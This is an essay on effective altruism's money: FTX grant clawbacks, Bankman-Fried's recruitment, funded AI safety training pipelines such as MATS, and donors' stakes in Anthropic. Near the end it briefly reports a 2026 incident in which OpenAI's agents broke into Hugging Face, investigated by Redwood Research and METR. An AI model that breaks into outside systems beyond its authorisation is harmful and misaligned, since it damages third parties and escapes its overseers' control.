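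The estate's lawyers contacted more than 300 non-profits that had together received over $200 million. They pursued the largest donations first and had collected about $70 million, roughly a third of the total, from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. They eventually decided the smallest grants would cost more to recover than they were worth. But people with grants below $50,000 had already received letters demanding repayment, Molly points out in *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team.

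Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of both CEA and 80,000 Hours, returned everything it had received in 2022 from FTX and its foundation, a total of $26,786,503 according to its *EV updates*. Some of the repayment came from other donors, who had agreed to this use of their money. Effective Ventures also announced that it would split its projects into independent organisations, so that a disaster at one would be less likely to threaten the others. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, could not simply return its FTX money. It says it had spent or committed the money before FTX's bankruptcy and ran out of funds in early 2023.

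For most grantees in the United States, the threat of having to repay their grants ended in November 2024, when the estate's deadline for filing new claims passed. People early in their careers had by then spent two years wondering whether they would have to pay back their salaries. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* lists exceptions for people the estate had already sued and those who had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A grantee from New Zealand commented that a six-year limit might apply there. Another commenter, whose grant had been small, waited until the deadline passed and then gave the whole amount to charity.

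### What a shared cause gave the employer

The cause Bankman-Fried shared with his staff gave him a ready supply of applicants. Alameda had about 30 employees roughly six months after its launch, and its co-founder had just been running one of the movement's central organisations. But cryptocurrency was booming in late 2017, and a former Jane Street trader could probably have hired quickly anyway. FTX is harder to judge because it had no complete list of its employees when it filed for bankruptcy, according to The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024), so nobody can readily count how many of them were effective altruists.

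Trust was worth more to Bankman-Fried, at least at first. Ding and Tallinn put $116 million into a firm with no track record, on better terms than strangers would have offered. The dispute over ownership suggests the founders may have trusted one another in the same way. Founders of an ordinary company tend to have lawyers settle who owns it before anyone starts work. If Alameda's executives left the question to goodwill, Bankman-Fried was the one who benefited.

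The evidence mostly suggests that hiring from the movement did not make staff loyal to Bankman-Fried. Half the firm walked out within about six months, even though the staff believed in its mission. Bouscal told TIME that every other longtime effective altruist there had left over the same concerns. These people were loyal to the cause, and they judged that Bankman-Fried was bad for it. But after they left, he rebuilt the firm with allies who had stayed, so later recruits had fewer colleagues inclined to question him.

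The clearest benefit to Bankman-Fried of hiring from the movement was weaker scrutiny. An early employee told TIME that his standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out against him, particularly those who wanted to work at effective altruist organisations later. An unhappy employee of an ordinary bank can move to a competitor whose managers do not care what the old boss thinks, but Bankman-Fried was a friend of people who ran or funded many of the places where an Alameda employee might want to work next. One person who did warn others recalled Bankman-Fried saying, in effect, that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over his critics.

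What Bankman-Fried's friends thought of him also mattered outside the movement. When Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" about four years after the first warnings.

### Whether the movement's leaders should have known

The leaders' defenders reply that nobody clearly warned the leaders. None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had reported a specific crime or foreseen anything like the eventual fraud, which prosecutors say began only in 2019. Kerry Vaughan, who publicised complaints from friends who had worked at early Alameda, wrote in a comment under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues that he was not accusing the movement's leaders of knowing about fraud. Someone who heard only that two founders had fallen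 out over management and shares could easily have taken it for an ordinary start-up quarrel. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of disagreements from her time at CEA.

The movement's own inquiry partly supports this defence. The law firm Mintz carried out dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents for Effective Ventures, and found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known about the criminal fraud. Effective Ventures published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, and acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. A leader who knew nothing about the fraud could still have had good reason not to recommend Bankman-Fried as an employer. *FTX-Funded Charity Effective Ventures Acted ‘Diligently’ Protecting Funds* reports that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales,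 found that the trustees of Effective Ventures had acted "diligently and quickly", but that finding concerned how they protected the charity's money after the collapse.

Professional investors and customers were deceived too, and they had more at stake and better means of checking. Semafor, in which Bankman-Fried had invested, set out the argument that a group of philosophers lacked the expertise to judge the warning signs, and that this was the job of journalists, regulators and the police. Cleary wrote that one of FTX's outside law firms was "directly involved" in hiding FTX's close relationship with Alameda from regulators and investors. ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* identifies the firm as Fenwick & West. FTX's former law firm and auditor later agreed to pay $66 million to settle customers' claims, according to The Block's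 *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million*.

This reply is good evidence that scrutiny can be weak even without a shared cause. FTX paid more than $25 million to settle the claims of six whistleblowers, and money alone seems to have been enough to keep their complaints quiet. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the leaders, because they had information that most outsiders did not. Investors in 2021 saw a successful young company, but MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky had reportedly heard that half the staff of FTX's sister firm had left because they considered its owner untrustworthy. They could have told someone who was thinking of working at FTX about this without auditing the company.

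The movement's leaders also had a reason to doubt the complaints, since the movement stood to receive a great deal of Bankman-Fried's money. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* says they had no way to know that FTX would collapse but had "every incentive to ignore warnings". This incentive does not prove that money was their motive. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for five years by 2018 and may simply have believed a friend. Either way, an applicant who asked one of the leaders about Alameda would have been relying on someone too close to its owner to give good advice.

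CEA had previously announced that it would develop a policy for vetting all its donors, Semafor reported, after American prosecutors charged another donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, over weak controls against money laundering. It also hired an outside firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. That research might have helped with a donor CEA didn't know, but its former chief executive and, by Semafor's account, its trustees already knew the relevant facts about Bankman-Fried.

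### Trading firms that hire, and a donor who does not

Trading firms can recruit from the movement without giving it anything. Jane Street employed Bankman-Fried after MacAskill had persuaded him to go into finance, and Trigg's employer got an MIT programmer who might otherwise have worked for a technology company or a university. The movement had supplied the moral argument and the firms offered high salaries for commercial reasons, so neither hire depended on a donation by the firm. Talented members can therefore end up enriching wealthy owners even when no donor is trying to recruit them.

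Such a firm has much less power over the people it hires. Bankman-Fried left Jane Street to start a competitor of sorts. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates before they founded GiveWell, as Matthews recounts, so finance also lost able people to charity. An effective altruist who thinks a manager there is dishonest can say so without risking a future job at CEA. Employees also choose where their donations go, whereas Alameda planned to donate half its profits itself, which left much of that choice to whoever controlled the firm.

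Dustin Moskovitz, by contrast, has paid for much of the movement without visibly hiring from it for Asana, the work-management software company he co-founded. Open Philanthropy, which he funds, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on bringing people into AI safety by the time of a report in the Anchorage Daily News. The report describes student clubs that help their members find jobs at AI start-ups and safety non-profits, but does not mention Asana as a destination. It is not a count of Asana's staff, and some of the company's engineers may well be effective altruists. But the grants would have been an odd way to recruit for Asana, since the courses he paid for taught students to see other employers as more important.

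Asana also had less use for recruits from the movement than Alameda did. A new trading firm with weak controls needs people who will trust its founder with large sums of money, and Alameda found them among people who shared its founder's beliefs. Asana sold ordinary products to ordinary customers, and could hire good engineers who had never heard of effective altruism.

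## Paying for student groups, fellowships and career grants

A student can go through the whole talent pipeline, from a university club to a paid fellowship, on donors' money without meeting or working for a donor. Moskovitz and Tuna have helped pay for programmes at most stages.

### From a campus club to a fellowship

A campus club that introduces students to AI safety may well get its budget from Kairos, a non-profit that supports such groups. Good Ventures lists an October 2024 grant of $886,285 to Kairos. According to Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*, the aim was "to improve the talent pipeline for the field of AI safety" by giving student groups advice, workshops, residencies and mentors.

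At that time Open Philanthropy also ran its own programme for university groups. It closed the programme in July 2025 and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy still thought student organisers were doing "extremely impactful work", but it believed Kairos could support them more actively.

The new scheme, the Pathfinder Fellowship, gives a club $500 to start with and then a budget that its organisers draft with a mentor. The money comes on a card with a spending cap, and some graduate organisers also get a stipend. Kairos expected to admit organisers by roughly the same standard as Open Philanthropy had, and to fund groups at similar levels. Open Philanthropy no longer picks the organisers, but its view of who would make a good one probably still affects who is chosen.

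A student AI safety club is likely to run a reading group. In 2023 many groups used AI Safety Fundamentals, a free curriculum developed by an OpenAI employee. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, teaches similar courses online. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary summary, reports that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 cohort went on to work full-time in AI safety. That is high for an online course, but people who already planned to enter the field had the most reason to sign up.

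A newcomer can get career advice from 80,000 Hours, the charity that once defended earning to give. The advice is free because donations cover the cost. The charity also lists vacancies, and its staff decide which employers to include. She could easily treat the list as a guide to which employers the field respects.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine-learning engineering to people who intend to work on alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists an Open Philanthropy grant to it of £845,790, about $1.04 million, in January 2025. Another grant that year gave ERA £1,876,458 for two research fellowship programmes and a conference, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*.

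MATS, a mentoring scheme that began as SERI MATS, describes itself as the largest research fellowship. Its winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows receive a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, plus travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. Each fellow also gets $24,000 worth of computing. Anyone aged 18 or over can apply, with or without experience in AI safety.

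The MATS application takes a few hours and includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for laboratory-style "empirical" research may then have to take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors, many of them from AI companies, read the remaining applications and rank the people they want. MATS then matches applicants with mentors based on both groups' rankings.

Much more detail is available for the summer 2026 cohort, thanks to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of how the programme picked its fellows. The analysis is on a separate website, but it reads as the programme's own internal work. For that cohort, a language model scored the applications before any mentor saw them. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

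score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical mark was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The research mark was multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects she had applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose every mark is out of ten, and our student earns an 8 for research in a distant field. Her 8 becomes 4.8, which adds 2.4 points to her score. A student with directly relevant experience would have got 4 points for the same mark. Our student loses 1.6 points, more than a perfect mark for soft skills could earn her.

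After the 12-week MATS fellowship, about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to *Applying to MATS*. A mentor's endorsement counts heavily in deciding who gets one. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists $2,321,550 for the winter 2024–25 cohort's extensions.

### Grants that go straight to individuals

Open Philanthropy has also chosen some recruits itself through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported PhD students in machine learning for up to five years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* puts the cost of that year's eleven students at about $1.84 million, or $167,000 each. The four classes from 2019 to 2022 had 33 students and cost about $7.5 million in total.

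The criteria for 2022 were academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI "a central focus of their research". The last criterion favours people who already share the funder's priorities, but once chosen, the fellows were largely free to decide what research was worth doing. Five of the eleven also held Vitalik Buterin fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally. That arrangement would have done little for a student looking for a funder with a different outlook.

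Open Philanthropy offered people changing careers grants for graduate study, unpaid internships, professional certificates or a few months of private study. Hazell (2023), who worked on AI governance there, asked experts what kinds of people the field lacked. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* described twelve kinds of people he hoped would apply, including a hardware engineer at a company such as Nvidia, an information security specialist, a lawyer who knew antitrust or liability law, a national security expert with experience of treaties, and someone with more than ten years of professional experience who wanted to move into policy.

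Few undergraduates would fit any of these descriptions. The list suggests that by the end of 2023 at least one grantmaker thought the field was short of experienced specialists, while most public attention was on its student clubs.

### From 2,200 applicants to about 90 jobs

The table below uses summer 2026 figures to roughly estimate how many applicants end up in the field. The third row comes from MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The last row is an estimate that assumes everyone accepted the offer and that this cohort will do as well as pre-2026 alumni, 75% of whom now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, according to MATS.

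| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | about 2,200 | 100% |
| Passed the central scoring | about 600 | 27% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | about 120 | 5% |
| Likely to work in the field afterwards | about 90 | 4% |

About one applicant in 24, or 4%, would therefore get a job in the field through this cohort. The figure for those who passed the central scoring is uncertain, because some MATS tables count 791 people at that stage in the empirical track alone. The 4% understates how many applicants will eventually enter the field, since some will find another way in and others will try again. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

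In a fundraising appeal for the 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. He described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but wanted money to expand. If 75% of fellows end up in the field, that is about $54,000 for each person who does.

This is probably too low for the current programme. A summer 2026 fellow got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, whereas a winter 2027 fellow gets $43,200 for both, not counting what MATS spends on housing and staff. If fellows use their full computing budgets, stipends and computing alone cost nearly $58,000 per person placed. Kidd's figure also looks too small to cover an extension. EA Crux Project gives a range of $5,000 to $40,000 per career change for programmes of this type. The top of that range is so close to Kidd's cost per fellow that it may be the cost of training someone, whether or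 not that person changed career.

None of these estimates accounts for what the fellows would otherwise have done. If half of those placed would have entered the field anyway, the cost per extra person doubles to about $109,000 on Kidd's figure, which a donor might still consider cheap. The true fraction affects this cost more than anything in the MATS accounts does, and it cannot be determined by counting where alumni work.

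Applying also takes time. If the first stage takes three hours and the coding test four, applicants for a cohort like that of summer 2026 would spend about 9,000 hours in total, or 75 hours for every offer. MATS doesn't pay them for that time. Candidates might learn something from a research test, but most of the people who did the work got no place.

The programme is also large compared with the field. EA Crux Project estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Kidd hoped to take 120 fellows every summer and 120 every winter. At a 75% success rate, those cohorts would supply 180 people a year, about a sixth of the 2025 total, though some would already have been in the field. Even so, about a hundred mentors have considerable influence over who becomes part of the next generation of researchers.

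### Why the grantmaker pays for training

Hazell made the general case for such programmes in 2025, after two years at Open Philanthropy. When he examined the numbers, he was surprised by how good the returns looked. Important institutions were competing for the few people who could do useful work immediately, and when they asked him for names, he often had fewer than he would have liked. Meanwhile, many clever people wanted to join the field but lacked the training and contacts. He argued that a three-month fellowship could supply both for just three months' salary.

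He also argued that because nobody in AI governance knew with much confidence which policies to aim for, talent was "one of the most robust bets we can make". A grant for a particular law is wasted if the law turns out to be a mistake, but a capable person can change her mind and work on something else. He expected the benefits to multiply because former fellows go on to train others.

Hazell largely credits a fellowship of this kind with his start in the field, so he knew from experience what one could do for a career. He was also recommending more of a system he had come through himself, and people whose fellowships did not help their careers are less likely to become grantmakers.

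One reader replied that the returns depend on what the talent is used for, and might be negative if the programmes end up recruiting for Anthropic. Another agreed that this was a legitimate worry, but cited figures showing that 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety and 10% work on making AI more capable, and thought the programmes were still worth funding at that ratio. They disagreed mainly about whether safety work inside an AI company does good, which placement rates don't measure.

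### The Washington Post report and Open Philanthropy's reply

In July 2023, the Washington Post reported that wealthy technology donors were recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight rogue AI. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over the previous year and a half, including Harvard, MIT and Columbia. Open Philanthropy was offering student leaders up to $80,000 a year, with $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. It had also given two Stanford teachers more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the "SERI" in SERI MATS.

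The article followed Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's AI alignment club. As a sophomore he cared about animal welfare and found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Then he joined the university's effective altruism group, and by 2022 he was convinced. He planned to recruit widely for the new club and "funnel" the most promising students onward, while avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". His invitation to other students offered free bubble tea and did not mention effective altruism.

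Mukobi's case is some evidence that these groups can change what a student works on. But he said he also changed his mind because AI was advancing quickly in 2022, which could have worried a student who had never met an effective altruist.

Open Philanthropy's public reply dealt mostly with the amounts. It said the article's figure of nearly half a billion dollars was its entire spending on AI over eight years, and that less than 5% had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. That is under $25 million, or roughly $3 million a year. Only someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city could get $80,000. One organiser's typical annual budget was about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat.

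The reply is persuasive about the amounts. That budget comes to $7,500, so twenty such groups would cost $150,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy set aside for one of its 2022 PhD fellows. However, the 5% figure may leave out the PhD fellowships and programmes like MATS, in which case the whole pipeline cost more.

The groups could have had a significant effect despite their small budgets. If a few thousand dollars' worth of pizza and books can change one future researcher's career, the low cost gives donors a reason to pay for more and critics a reason to worry. The Post also complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms like racist algorithms. Open Philanthropy answered that such harms deserve a robust response, and that both problems arise when AI systems fail to behave as their designers intended.

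Paul Edwards, one of the two Stanford teachers, raised a different problem. He had noticed AI safety writers correcting one another's work in online forums. He found the result very readable, but thought it created "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Students who learn the subject from these forums may never hear the objections of a professor who thinks the premise is wrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* has since made a similar point about the field's researchers, saying that they got rid of academia's baggage by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

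### How Ahmed and her colleagues described the community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher then at Princeton, told the Post that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas. In a 2024 study of those structures, she and her colleagues treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and asked what practices keep it going.

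"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" concludes that effective altruists, people who think mainly about the far future and people who study existential risk have merged into a single community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. The paper examines four of the community's activities: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It predicts that the community's ideas will keep their influence despite criticism, because members have spread into companies, universities and policy organisations.

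The study helps explain why paying for a reading group might matter more than its budget suggests. Newcomers encounter the community's reading list, forecasts and career advice at about the same time, and each makes the others more convincing. A prize competition can then pay them for working on a problem the community has defined.

Ahmed and her colleagues aimed to describe a community and did not measure its effect on anybody's career. They also chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, including researchers in AI ethics. Those groups also have conferences, reading lists and donors, as does nearly every academic discipline, so without a comparison it is hard to say how much of what they describe is particular to AI safety. The paper appeared in a special issue with a critical purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes its claim that the power,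 wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science journals publish.

### Who applies and who gets through

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left. Their average age was 32.4, and they were highly educated. The survey covered effective altruists in general, so it is only a rough guide to people entering AI safety. It also can't show whether funders prefer such people or such people are just more likely to get involved.

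MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives separate figures for how many men and women applied and how many met the mentors' standard in each of four cohorts. In summer 2026, 918 men and 430 women applied, and 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women met the standard. In two of the three earlier cohorts, women passed at a higher rate than men. Over all four cohorts, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) passed.

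So the imbalance arises almost entirely before anyone at MATS reads an application. Men made up 67% of the summer 2026 applicants whose sex MATS recorded, close to their share of the 2024 survey. If women had passed at the men's rate that summer, about 36 would have got through instead of 30. The share of women among applicants rose from 24% to 31% over the four cohorts. MATS has no record of sex for more than a third of the latest applicants, and the missing data could shift these numbers somewhat.

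MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank the risks from AI, and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this score, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The programme considers the question an easy and effective way to screen for people who are in the field for the right reasons.

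A high score may partly reflect wide reading or general ability, so the fourfold gap may not be due entirely to agreement. But if MATS uses the question as a screen, some applicants will be turned down because they disagree with the programme about which dangers matter most. This weakens Hazell's argument that talent is a safe bet under uncertainty, because people who all rank the risks in the same order offer little protection if that order is wrong. There is no evidence that Coefficient Giving or any donor wrote the reference order, and the grantmaker's influence here consists of its decision to fund MATS.

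Applicants with connections in the field also did better. Mentors ranked 19.6% of those who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. These referees may be vouching for real experience, so the gap is not necessarily favouritism. Most of the applicants whom mentors ranked, 140 of 189, had no such referee. Having taken part in more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses, made almost no difference.

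Education is harder to judge. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, applicants are becoming less formally qualified, but its table shows the share with doctorates rising from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts before summer 2026. The table gives 8% for that summer, but it leaves out a quarter of the applicants. These figures don't support any conclusion about whether the programme is opening up to people without degrees.

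MATS probably turns away some people who would have done well. Application materials accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. Mentors could rate only the people they had admitted, so nobody knows how the others would have performed.

The people these programmes miss are most likely those who never applied. MATS normally expects participants to work in person for 40 hours a week over 12 weeks, which is far easier for a recent graduate than for a lawyer with children and a practice. Its stipend is equivalent to about $83,000 a year, probably a large pay cut for the Nvidia engineer on Hazell's list. A grantmaker that wants experienced specialists can still end up with mostly young recruits, because the programmes it funds are easiest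 for young people to attend.

Donors also affect who applies, since a student at a university with a funded club is more likely to hear of MATS than a student at one without. Many of the early groups the Post listed were at famous universities. Pathfinder now takes applications from organisers around the world, but each group still depends on somebody at the university wanting to start it.

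## When donors own shares in the companies that hire

A donor who pays to train AI safety researchers and also owns part of an AI company can profit when the company hires those researchers. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both been in this position. Both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and both have funded work in the field it recruits from.

A donor's shares can matter even if the donor doesn't steer anybody, because someone has to decide which programmes to expand and whether to support groups that want to shut the companies down. A student can't easily correct for a shareholder's preferences, because the same person may have put money into both her course and her future employer.

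### The OpenAI grant and the board seat

The earliest large tie of this kind came through a grant rather than shares. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a $30 million grant, paid at $10 million a year. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, according to Good Ventures, oversee safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI was a non-profit, so the grant bought no stake in it. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation still own no part of OpenAI.

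Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the research the money would pay for. Karnofsky later said the seat was a way to help with OpenAI's governance for a few years at a crucial early stage.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were already close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky married Daniela, and in 2025 he took a job at Anthropic.

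None of this shows that the grant was a favour to friends. Few people worried about advanced AI in 2017, and a grantmaker who knew the subject was likely to know most of them. But disclosure only alerted readers to the ties and did not provide a second opinion from someone without them.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI wanted something other than the cash. If $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, he reasoned, it benefited instead from Open Philanthropy's public support for it as an AI safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. An endorsement from the field's biggest funder could help OpenAI recruit by reassuring researchers who were unsure about working there.

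OpenAI raised roughly $135 million as a non-profit. If that total includes the Open Philanthropy grant, the grant made up about 22% of it, a far larger share than the founders' billion-dollar pledge would have suggested in 2017. So OpenAI may have needed the money, which weakens both Hoffman's inference and the defence that OpenAI would easily have found it elsewhere.

Karnofsky's defenders say he made room for safety and governance concerns on OpenAI's board and encouraged the company's leaders to spend time on them. They also concede that one director's influence is hard to isolate, since a board can reach the same decision without him.

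### The early investors in Anthropic

Tallinn had known Dario Amodei for years through MIRI. Semafor reports that he offered to fund safety research at OpenAI while Amodei worked there, but did not end up funding it. During the pandemic, Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company and contacted him.

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an Estonian report, gives the company's valuation at the time as $623 million. Moskovitz invested in the same round, "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money", as Tuna told Forbes India. FTX invested $500 million in 2022, but its bankruptcy administrators have since sold those shares to repay creditors, so only Tallinn and Moskovitz are still relevant here.

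Tallinn has never disclosed the exact size of his stake, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*. He told Äripäev that several later funding rounds had heavily diluted it. If he invested all of his roughly $60 million at the 2021 valuation, he started with nearly 10% of the company. His share would then have shrunk by about seven-eighths, to the 1.15% that Forbes estimates, while its value grew 260-fold.

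By 2023 Tallinn thought his plan to displace careless money had failed. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, and told Semafor that it could have released its chatbot much earlier but had waited. But he was not sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, even though such a ban could destroy much of the value of his largest known investment.

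### Where the trainees go

Training programmes publish figures on what their alumni do, but the headline figures group people by subject, not employer. An Anthropic employee who studies the inner workings of Claude would count toward the 75% of MATS alumni who work in the field, and so would someone at a non-profit who tests Claude for dangerous abilities.

The 80% figure from the argument over Hazell's essay has the same limitation. It includes people who work on safety inside the companies but doesn't show how many, which is the number a critic of the donors most needs to know.

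Donors' training programmes can't be a major source of Anthropic's workforce as a whole, though they could still supply a large part of its safety teams, which are much smaller. Anthropic had more than 800 employees in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By the autumn of 2026 it had 5,300, KSL reports, an increase of about 4,500. Even if everyone in two MATS cohorts of 120 people each had joined Anthropic, they would have made up only about 5% of that increase.

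Donors also fund jobs outside the companies, including jobs investigating those companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and another non-profit, METR, to analyse the breach. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

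Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He adds in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that regulators could later hire the people who work there. A funder who wanted only to fill vacancies at AI companies would probably not fund rival employers that compete for the same researchers.

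### What one hire is worth to a shareholder

Rough arithmetic helps to show how strong the financial motive could be. Forbes estimated the Moskovitz and Tuna stake in Anthropic at $500 million in mid-November 2025. The latest completed funding round, in September, had valued the company at $183 billion, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Anthropic підняла оцінку до $183 млрд після інвестраунду на $13 млрд*. But Forbes Ukraine's *Розробник Claude готується до IPO раніше за OpenAI* reported that investors were already negotiating a round at $300 billion to $350 billion. The stake was therefore somewhere between these two fractions of the company:

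$500 million ÷ $183 billion = 0.27%

$500 million ÷ $350 billion = 0.14%

If one trainee added $10 million more to Anthropic's value than the person it would otherwise have hired, the couple's shares would gain $27,000 at the lower valuation, or $14,000 at the higher one. The $10 million is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true number.

| Assumed rise in Anthropic's value from one hire | Gain to the stake, company worth $183 billion | Gain to the stake, company worth $350 billion |
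|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2,700 | $1,400 |
| $10 million | $27,000 | $14,000 |
| $77 million | $210,000 | $110,000 |

MATS spends about $54,000, on the low estimate, for each fellow who ends up in the field. A donor who paid that much to gain $27,000 from each fellow who joined Anthropic would lose half his money even if all of those fellows did. If only one in ten did, he would spend $540,000 for each $27,000 gained.

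The last row of the table deliberately and greatly overstates what one more recruit adds to Anthropic's value. It uses the company's average value per employee in May 2025, when it had about 800 staff and a valuation of $61.5 billion, but most of that value depends on models, computers and customers that the company would have without that recruit. Even on this assumption, paying for training would be profitable only if more than a quarter of the fellows placed in the field went to Anthropic and would not have gone there otherwise.

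A desire to profit from recruits is a poor explanation for what Moskovitz and Tuna fund, because they had given away more than $4 billion by the end of 2025 and could have made money in much easier ways.

Tallinn could more plausibly profit. With 1.15% of Anthropic, he would gain $115,000 from a hire who added $10 million to its value, about twice the cost of training her. He would break even if nearly half the fellows placed in the field went to Anthropic because of the programme, which is unlikely but not absurd.

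Decisions that affect the whole company are a bigger worry than hiring. A law that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would have reduced the value of the Moskovitz and Tuna stake by $50 million in November 2025. A 10% fall from the offering price would cost Tallinn about $1.6 billion, or thirty times what he gave away in 2024. If owning shares affects these donors' choices at all, it probably affects whether they support people who want to slow or stop the companies. Those choices also affect recruitment, because campaigners for a pause need salaries.

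### Whether moving the shares removes the conflict

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they also wanted to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy. According to KSL, the couple have not said which non-profit now holds the shares.

The transfer does answer the simplest objection, because if the shares belong to a charity, Moskovitz can't spend the proceeds on himself, and a grant that helps Anthropic won't make him richer. Tallinn is not publicly known to have made a comparable transfer.

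But the couple still have a reason to want a high share price. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at its public offering. If the couple's fraction of the company had stayed the same since November 2025, their stake would have been worth between $2 billion and $4 billion, though dilution will have reduced that somewhat. For comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026. Someone who intends to donate nearly everything may care more about how much she can give to malaria programs than about how much she can spend on herself, so moving the stake to charity may not make her indifferent to the share price.

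Selling the shares in November 2025 would have made the couple look more impartial. It would have raised about $500 million, but it would have cost the charities most of the later gains. The couple could reasonably think that looking impartial wasn't worth that much.

They could reduce the remaining doubt more easily by naming the non-profit. Outsiders could then see who controls it, and whether the people who vote the shares or decide when to sell them also have a say in AI grants. None of these measures would affect family ties and friendships. Karnofsky's marriage and career connect Anthropic to his former colleagues at Open Philanthropy, whoever owns the shares.

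### The dispute over working at AI companies

How much harm a conflict of interest could do depends on whether these companies are good places for safety-minded people to work. If they are, a donor who nudges recruits toward Anthropic helps the world and benefits slightly himself, but otherwise he makes the danger from AI worse.

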